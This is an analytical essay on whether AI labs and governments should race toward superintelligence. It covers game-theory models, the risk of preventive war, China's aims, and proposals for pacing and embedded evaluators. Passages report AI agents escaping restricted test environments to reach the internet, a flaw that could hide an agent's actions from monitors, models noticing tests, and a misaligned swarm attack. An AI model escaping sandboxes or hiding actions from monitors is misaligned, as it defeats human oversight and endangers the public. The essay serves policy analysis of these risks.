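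The "someone else will do it" justification works only if a reckless lab is likely to build superintelligence and a careful lab has a much better chance of doing so safely. Häggström lists this justification among the likely reasons why the labs continue, along with the belief that their own company should be first, confidence that they can handle the danger, and commercial incentives. He adds that explaining the labs' behaviour does not excuse it.

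A lab that cites a rival to justify acting without people's consent should also welcome any arrangement that would stop both labs, since the people put at risk would prefer that neither took the risk. Supporting laws that could block its own models is some evidence that a lab would welcome this. Accepting a decision to block them when it was about to win would be stronger evidence.

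## Does racing make rivals race?

Part of the racing argument's sixth premise is that a careful lab or country can speed up without making its rivals speed up too. In the last worked example, racing could raise the expected value from 0.45 to 0.565 because it made the careful lab much more likely to be first. If the rival speeds up just as much, the careful lab is no more likely to be first but the extra risk remains, so the expected value falls to 0.385, below the 0.45 expected without racing.

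### The security dilemma

A state that arms to protect itself can frighten its neighbours into arming too, because it might use its weapons against them. Everyone may end up less safe even though nobody planned to attack. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic analysis of it in 1978. The dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

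AI is close to that worst case. A model that finds flaws in its owner's software can find the same flaws in an enemy's, and a datacentre looks much the same from a satellite whether its owner is designing vaccines or planning a war. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of AI are often wrong. A government that doesn't know how far ahead its rival is, or what the rival intends, has reason to assume the worst.

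Supporters of Amodei's entente strategy see it as a way to keep democracies safe. Beijing presumably sees it as a chip blockade followed by a drive for military superiority, with an offer to share the benefits only as the fourth step. A promise by the leader in the race to stop and work on safety would not reassure its rivals much either, because they can't observe its intentions and would already have lost if the promise turned out to be false.

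A government might also want the most powerful AI to strengthen its economy or dominate other countries, and it would then race whatever its rivals did. American restraint would do nothing to slow such a government, though it might do a lot to slow one that races out of fear. Game theory provides an exact way to describe this difference.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing out of national self-interest from four assumptions:

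1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. At least one other country is racing to AGI or probably will.

On this view, they suggest, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the payoffs in three stages as they add their objections. These are the payoffs to one country, and the game looks the same from the other side:

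| | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The racing view** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Doubting the winner's advantage** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Adding the gains from cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, a country whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, traces the common complaint that we would like to stop but can't to this structure.

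If two countries are in a true prisoner's dilemma, advocates of racing are right that it doesn't provoke the rival. The rival would race whatever the first country did, so restraint would only leave that country behind.

The second row reflects the dangers of a race, which lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owner, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each follow their instructions. Solving alignment would remove only the first, though aligned AI might help with the rest. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, for instance by leaving leaders less time to decide.

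Racing is still the better choice in either case, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Making a race worse for everybody doesn't by itself give any one country a reason to stay out of it.

The third row lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. They are right that it is no longer strictly dominant, because if its rival holds back, a country does equally well by racing or holding back. But racing is still never worse, and it is better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

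Only the last row changes the best choice. Mutual restraint is now worth 5, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to reduce the dangers and perhaps the risk of war. This makes the game a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each country wants to do whatever the other does, whether that is holding back or racing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

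So the argument depends on how much cooperation is worth, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't address how likely it is. They could have reached a similar result without the bonus for cooperation. They reduce the payoff for the dangers of AI only when both countries race, but a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowered the payoff for racing alone to 2 in the third row, a country would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. A defender of racing therefore has to believe that a lone racer would be fairly safe.

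Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race regardless. They think this is never certain, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The opponent may decide that it has to race to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint has become impossible. The belief in a race could then be self-fulfilling.

### When racing is the best choice regardless

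Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, calculate when the prisoner's dilemma applies. In their model, two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. One of them is bound to develop AGI first. The model has four quantities:

- *A* is the value of developing AGI first.
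- *B* is the value of coming second and adopting AGI after the other country has developed it.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when the other accelerates. It is less than 0.5.
- *c* is the expected cost to each country, from catastrophe or war for example, if either of them accelerates.

Accelerating is the best choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

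Countries that go at the same pace each have a 0.5 chance of being first. One that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − *x*, an increase of 0.5 − *x*. Coming first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*, so the left side is the expected gain from accelerating alone. The country must weigh this gain against the cost *c*.

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *c* is 3, a country that expects the other to hold back should hold back too.

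If the other country accelerates, however, both countries already bear *c*. Accelerating as well doesn't increase it and still brings the gain of 1.8. A race is therefore stable however large *c* is, and mutual restraint is also stable if *c* exceeds 1.8. When *c* is 3, holding back is better only if the other country is more than 60% likely to hold back too (1.8 ÷ 3). When *c* is 18, that threshold falls to 10%.

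This result is awkward for people who race because they think AI is dangerous, since the more dangerous they think accelerated development is, the more they should worry about provoking a rival into it. In the model, a country's racing gives its rival a new reason to race only when *c* is large enough that the rival might otherwise have held back; when *c* is small, the rival would have raced anyway.

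The racers' best reply is that the rival may not see the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks in the same way, which they list as a limit of their model. If one country puts *c* at 3 and the other at 1, the less worried country accelerates whatever the other does, and the worried one then does better by accelerating too. The less worried country is the careless rival that the racing argument describes. Persuading that rival of the danger would remove the problem, so a worried country has a reason to share its evidence about AI risk.

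The model also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it added 2 to the expected loss, more than the 1.8 a country gained by racing, the country would do better to hold back even if its rival was certain to race. Katja Grace's argument about arms races relies on this possibility, which seems at least as realistic as a fixed loss, since an accident could happen in either of two hurried projects.

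Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, each country earns returns from ordinary AI progress. Cooperation can survive even when racing would be best in a single round, because each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat is effective if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, both countries earn more at the careful pace than in a race, and each can detect the other's cheating. Short timelines weaken the threat, because a country that expects AGI in the next round has little to fear from punishment in later ones.

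*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate as the game goes on. These risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

### The Manhattan Trap

A rival that can't win a race can try to stop it by force. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that justify a race to superintelligence also make such an attempt likely.

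They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Without that advantage there would be little to win, and nobody would be racing if governments didn't think this way.

A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. It must also overcome nuclear deterrence. The United States might win an all-out war with China, for example, but would not risk losing a major city to do so. If American superintelligence could disarm China before it retaliated, that risk would no longer protect China, and its leaders would have to consider attacking while they still could.

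Such an attack might hit datacentres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or possibly small nuclear weapons. The attacker would be betting that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about advanced AI in which countries that had fallen behind regularly attacked the leader. They also note that advocates of racing have given rivals clear grounds for alarm, as when Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

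They find three ways in which a country could race without a serious risk of war, and each has a problem:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then they would not be racing either, and the country would have no rival to beat.
- The country might hide its progress. This is unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous datacentres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers. The original Manhattan Project was much easier to hide, and Soviet spies got into it anyway.
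- Its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary. The race would then have to be dangerously close, with nearly all AI resources going into speed.

This last problem is serious for Alexander's Plan C and Aschenbrenner's plan, because the long lead that both require gives a rival more reason to attack. A rival might be especially tempted to attack during the pause, because the leader would be close to superintelligence but would not yet have it.

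Spying makes the leader's position even harder. If rivals can steal its work, the lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to use force. Strong security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. They infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. That conclusion depends on the gap between 10 and 1, which they justify by the dangers of a race but don't measure.

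Another of their examples shows how cooperation could fail. Suppose the United States thinks it could build superintelligence with a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government that puts its own survival first would go ahead, despite the risk to everyone. But it would hold back if an agreement and inspections cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%. Racers and critics often disagree about how far such measures could lower that chance.

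### Would anyone really attack?

Rendall and colleagues agree that racing is dangerous but have doubts about preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over computing that looks harmless.

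Most governments are probably somewhere between being ignorant of superintelligence and being ready to fight over it, which is a good objection to the claim that they must be one or the other. A government can take AI seriously enough to subsidise chips and hurry its companies along without being sure enough that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage to risk losing its cities over it. Such a government would race but not attack, which the two assumptions of *The Manhattan Trap* don't allow for.

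However, its beliefs could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if one country's leading AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed. Even without a planned attack, an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

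In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon is sceptical that the prize exists. As Rendall and colleagues report, he argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. He adds that a brilliant weapon design has to go through procurement and production before it can threaten anyone. He also asks how people can define a superintelligence constructively if they can't yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable.

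Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have related doubts about whether a lead in AI would let one country dominate another. Suppose AI progresses through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. Gaining a large lead may be hard, because a follower can steal a model or train its own on the leader's outputs. An intelligence explosion could produce that lead more quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

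If Fearon is right, the main national-security reason to race largely disappears, and so does the main reason to attack a country that is ahead. In RAND's formula, *A* would be only a little larger than *B*, and racing would seldom be worth even a small risk. But both countries would have to believe him, because a false fear of losing the nuclear deterrent could still make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

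The safety-minded argument for racing would still apply even if no army could ever use superintelligence, because a careless rival could still lose control of its own system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their arguments also count against racing that is done for moral reasons. Their points about the dangers that racing adds and its effect on rivals do, but their doubts about military dominance don't address the risk of such an accident.

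### Is China racing?

A careful American lab certainly has rivals at home trying to reach superintelligence, but it is much less clear whether China is trying to get there first.

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race, or clear public signs, in what China says or does, that it wants to beat the United States. They rely partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, whose *The Most Dangerous Fiction* attacks the idea that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. He writes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no public evidence of such a race in China's rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources.

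In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that anyone was in a full race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. Chinese companies in particular have released many of their best models for anyone to download, which a government would probably not allow if it expected the winner to rule the world.

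American policy has been inconsistent too. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US pursue AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Yet the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips and now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which would benefit from one. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that some copyright rules would damage America's chances against China. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Some people in the industry surely believe what they say about China, and their self-interest doesn't make it false. But the public hears about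 the threat largely from this industry.

There is evidence on the other side. In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. NBC News reported in an October 2025 headline that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence", and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite that report.

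Chinese companies are also spending heavily. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. The backers of Stargate planned to spend about seven times as much per year. But American export controls would have made it hard for China to match that spending on advanced chips, so its lower spending is weak evidence that it did not want to spend more.

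The official goals are also broader than superintelligence. A country can lead in AI by putting it into factories, hospitals and government offices, and Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about this than about building frontier models. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about such uses. Wu and Liang speak for their companies, not the government, though a Chinese company can't pursue a project this important for long without the government's consent.

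China's state fund for the chip industry offers a rare chance to look for a reaction to American policy. The government and other state-backed investors put about 139 billion yuan into the first phase in 2014. The second phase, in 2019, had about 204 billion, and the third, in 2024, had 344 billion. The largest increase came after the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, as the security dilemma would predict. But the fund began eight years before those controls and was already growing, so China would probably have spent much of this money anyway.

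On balance, the public record shows that China wants to be strong in AI and independent of American chips, but not that its government is racing to build superintelligence. A secret project is possible, but Katzke and Futerman's point that such a project would be hard to hide applies to China as much as to the United States. Outsiders would probably notice the construction of enormous datacentres, although they might miss a plan to steal a finished model.

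If China is mainly following American labs, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning model, an American lab that goes faster can speed up China's progress even if it frightens no one. Each advance at the frontier tends to help less careful developers reach the same level sooner.

A supporter of racing can reasonably answer that China's aims might change within months and that a lead is insurance against this. But this supports something milder than a race. Katzke and Futerman distinguish between keeping a general technological advantage, which was the dominant aim in American politics when they wrote, and sprinting to superintelligence. The United States could guard its model weights, restrict chip exports and keep its companies competitive without announcing a plan to dominate everyone else. Chip controls would still worry Beijing, but probably much less than a second Manhattan Project would.

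### Hurrying through the dangerous period

In "Racing toward clarity", her paper in the 2025 collection, Cornell University political scientist Sarah Kreps argues the opposite, that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that commissioned the collection with RAND, says the contributors disagree about whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

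Kreps worries about the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what it will do and who is closest to it. Two countries that guess differently may both think they would win a war. Faster development would shorten this period. Rendall and colleagues also cite her on the possibility that AI will give leaders better information and make them less prone to errors of judgement, which would help prevent wars that start by mistake.

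Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, takes the other side in the same collection, in a paper titled "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster". Rendall and colleagues cite him for two of the dangers: competition encourages developers to loosen their restraints, and an intelligence explosion could quickly give one state a decisive advantage. Elsewhere, Brundage and Grace Werner have argued that getting ahead is harder than catching up. In that case, a race might lead everyone to abandon caution and still leave no clear winner.

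For Kreps to be right, racing must shorten the period before AGI enough to outweigh any increase in the annual risk of a major war. Suppose, with invented figures, that the period lasts ten years and the risk is 4% a year. The total risk is then about 34%. If racing cuts the period to five years and the annual risk stays the same, the total falls to about 18%. But if racing also doubles the annual risk to 8%, the total is about 34% again, and racing has not made the countries any safer.

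This comparison leaves out the arrival of AGI. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes "state risks", which last as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from "step risks", which come from making a particular transition. Going faster reduces state risks by shortening the exposure, but it doesn't reduce step risks, and it makes them worse if people arrive less prepared. War through misjudgement before AGI is a state risk, so Kreps's argument applies to it. Losing control of the first superintelligence is mostly a step risk, so her argument is a weak reason to hurry for people who fear that most.

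It is also uncertain how much clarity AGI would bring. People may not all agree on when it has arrived, and AI would keep improving afterwards, so governments would soon be guessing about the next stage. Clarity could even increase the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues think disbelief in superintelligence makes preventive war less likely for now. A rapid race could end that disbelief just as one country was pulling ahead, when the other would have the strongest reason to attack.

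## Could a coordinated slowdown do better than racing?

The rest of premise 6 is that no coordinated alternative does better than racing. If one does, a careful lab has no good reason to race, however dangerous its rivals are. In the worked example for premise 5, merely trying for an agreement was better than racing if the attempt had more than about a one-in-three chance of success.

The alternatives to racing differ in who has to cooperate. A company could pause alone. Western labs could agree to slow down, or their governments could force them to. The United States and China could reach an agreement. If they don't, each could threaten to sabotage the other's attempts to build superintelligence.

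### One company stops alone

A company can pause unilaterally without anyone else verifying it, but rivals are unlikely to follow unless they can see that the pause is real. Anthropic objected in June 2026 that a unilateral pause would only change which company leads. That would make things worse if the company that paused was more careful than the others.

Events in the autumn gave this objection some support. Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it got better at spotting misuse, and it postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plans.

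But "only" is too strong. Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a leader with a three-month lead stops, the runner-up needs three months to reach the same level, and every later advance comes about three months later than it would have. This delay is a small, one-time gain. A conditional pause like the one Irving proposed would let the leader find out whether others will follow before it gives up its lead.

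Restraint can also spread from one lab to another. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Companies would be far less likely to copy a long pause than a cheap safeguard. But a short pause may not frighten investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that shares of Anthropic, which had recently gone public, rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the delay and a related safety measure.

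Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That seems inconsistent with the June objection, since stopping would still change only who was in front. The two positions are consistent if being in front is valuable only to a company that can build AI safely, though Anthropic itself would judge whether it can.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In July 2026, employees of frontier labs published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter called for international control over when developers build AI above a specified capability level.

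Amodei used the same phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He writes that trying to solve alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

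He is probably right about the experiments, but governments could also have used the time to set up an inspectorate, train its staff or start negotiating with China. None of that required agents that could hack Hugging Face. A slowdown in 2023 might have given governments a three-year start on the institutions Amodei now wants.

Two developments changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Then came the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a swarm with the same misalignment and more ability could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wants every frontier company to behave as if the attack had happened to it. His plan has three steps:

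1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
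3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators at once, whatever its competitors did. He doesn't think the steps have to happen strictly in order.

This plan keeps most of the racing argument. Amodei still expects authoritarian states to build powerful AI if democracies don't, and thinks it matters a great deal who builds it first. His reason for dismissing the 2023 pause is a version of premise 4, that alignment research needs frontier models. But he drops the assumption that companies in democracies can't do better than race one another. He promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead.

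In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, columnist Aditya Sinha objects that Amodei wants America to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. Amodei's plan relies on chip controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. Sinha compares the plan with a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In that model, the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be and how sure anyone is that the prize exists.

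In one possible outcome, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. Amodei's plan tries to prevent this by restricting the follower's chips. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and restricting its chips doesn't make it more afraid. Sinha complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

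Chip controls could still limit how fast a follower races if it isn't persuaded of the danger, so the model doesn't show that they are useless. But it does suggest that Amodei has neglected an easier measure, which is to show China any evidence American labs have that their systems are getting out of control. Doing so would help even an American government that cared only about staying ahead.

### Slowing the Western labs

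An agreement on pace has to include every frontier lab in the democracies, because one company that ignores it could endanger everyone. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours. But as Sinha points out, none of them named a rate, so their support didn't commit them to anything. He writes that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI had called Trump to stop a proposed industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs.

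Such an agreement may also be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that pacing can look like competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises problems under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

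Officials were sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* attributes the "moat-digging" remark to Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The department's current antitrust chief offered to meet with any worried lab. By mid-October the department was reportedly considering new guidance, but no exemption appears to have followed.

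Kanter's assurance covers the easier part of the problem. Under a 2014 government statement, companies can already normally share technical information about cyber threats. The statement doesn't settle whether they can agree on how fast to develop their products, as pacing requires.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, argues that the leading duopoly needs no permission to slow down. This is a good answer to any lab that claims the law forces it to hurry, but a weaker one to a lab that would slow down further if it knew its competitors would too, since an agreement would provide that assurance. Sacks also thinks legal liability already makes misalignment expensive. Sinha replies that liability comes after the harm, and that nobody can insure against a global catastrophe. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

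A law would solve the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its competitors. In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists them:

- Companies assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
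- Government agencies or licensed testers examine the model, and regulators can block it.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable new model can't help build its successors during a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency can extend the period.
- Regulators stop companies from passing certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

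The waiting period comes closest to a speed limit. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor because it keeps AI from speeding up its own development before people have studied the latest model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Häggström wants AI development to stop, and he finds 14 days absurd. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where only stopping the car would be safe. Häggström first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would be more accurate.

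If, as Häggström supposes, six more generations of Claude separate full recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability, waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could keep doing research during each wait. Häggström's criticism of the 14-day voluntary period is therefore fair, but the longer legal one could make a substantial difference.

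The 90-day waits could also use up the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to 12 months. If each wait delayed American labs by the full 90 days and China didn't slow down, the lead would be gone after two to four model generations.

Supporters of pacing answer that China would slow down too. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. *America First* makes a similar argument from a rough estimate of what went into a new model by the Chinese company Moonshot, though it admits this is speculation. It adds that American companies could keep their lead by slowing their public releases more than their internal progress.

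Continuing to improve models in private might work against China, but it would still be racing, and it would defeat much of the purpose of pacing because the dangerous work happens inside the labs. To be safe for everyone, pacing has to slow internal development. How long the American lead would then last depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American ones, which nobody has measured well.

People who want a full halt would not consider any of these limits enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes safe AI is possible. One objection, following Häggström's analogy of the driver and the precipice,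 is that none of these reasons shows how far AI development can go before it ends in disaster.

### Outsiders inside the labs

Someone has to check that labs are keeping to any limit on pace, and testing finished models is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: a model can do serious harm inside a company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may realise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the Hugging Face attack supports its case, since OpenAI never meant to release the prototype responsible.

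Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Only evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its approval to publish.

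Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but said the agreements did not provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The corporate signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary.

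In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators can restrain anyone. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that governments require those supervisors and back the requirement with the threat of heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects embedded evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

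Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the lab staff they work beside will eventually apply to join them, but matching lab salaries may leave evaluators dependent on the same investors. Sacks says METR already shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued that anyone evaluating a lab should have no other significant business with it.

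OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume training after its September pause, which shows how little authority outsiders have. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, once it had tightened security and cut off internet access. During OpenAI's own tests, AI agents had found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood, later reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

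Amodei has since conceded much of Karpf's point. He wrote in November that self-regulation is not enough and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. This doesn't answer Karpf's complaint that Amodei tends to ask for rules that suit Anthropic. Rules that apply only to frontier companies could also help established ones if they make it harder for others to reach the frontier. But regulatory capture is an incomplete explanation for Amodei's position, as Sinha says, because the government that would regulate Anthropic has been punishing it.

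Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries instead that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Courts, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of officials misusing that power, but they would also slow decisions that a regulator might have to make within days.

### An agreement with China

An international agreement could remove the main reason Amodei gives for staying ahead. The US and Chinese governments would both have to want one, and neither was enthusiastic. Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Chinese readers could reasonably conclude this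 from a plan that would slow China's access to chips and is meant to keep America in front.

Amodei proposes starting small in negotiations with China. He describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and he offers the Cold War SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as a model for it.

Satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but they can't measure how fast AI is improving itself. Sinha notes that a datacentre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. He prefers the example of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance.

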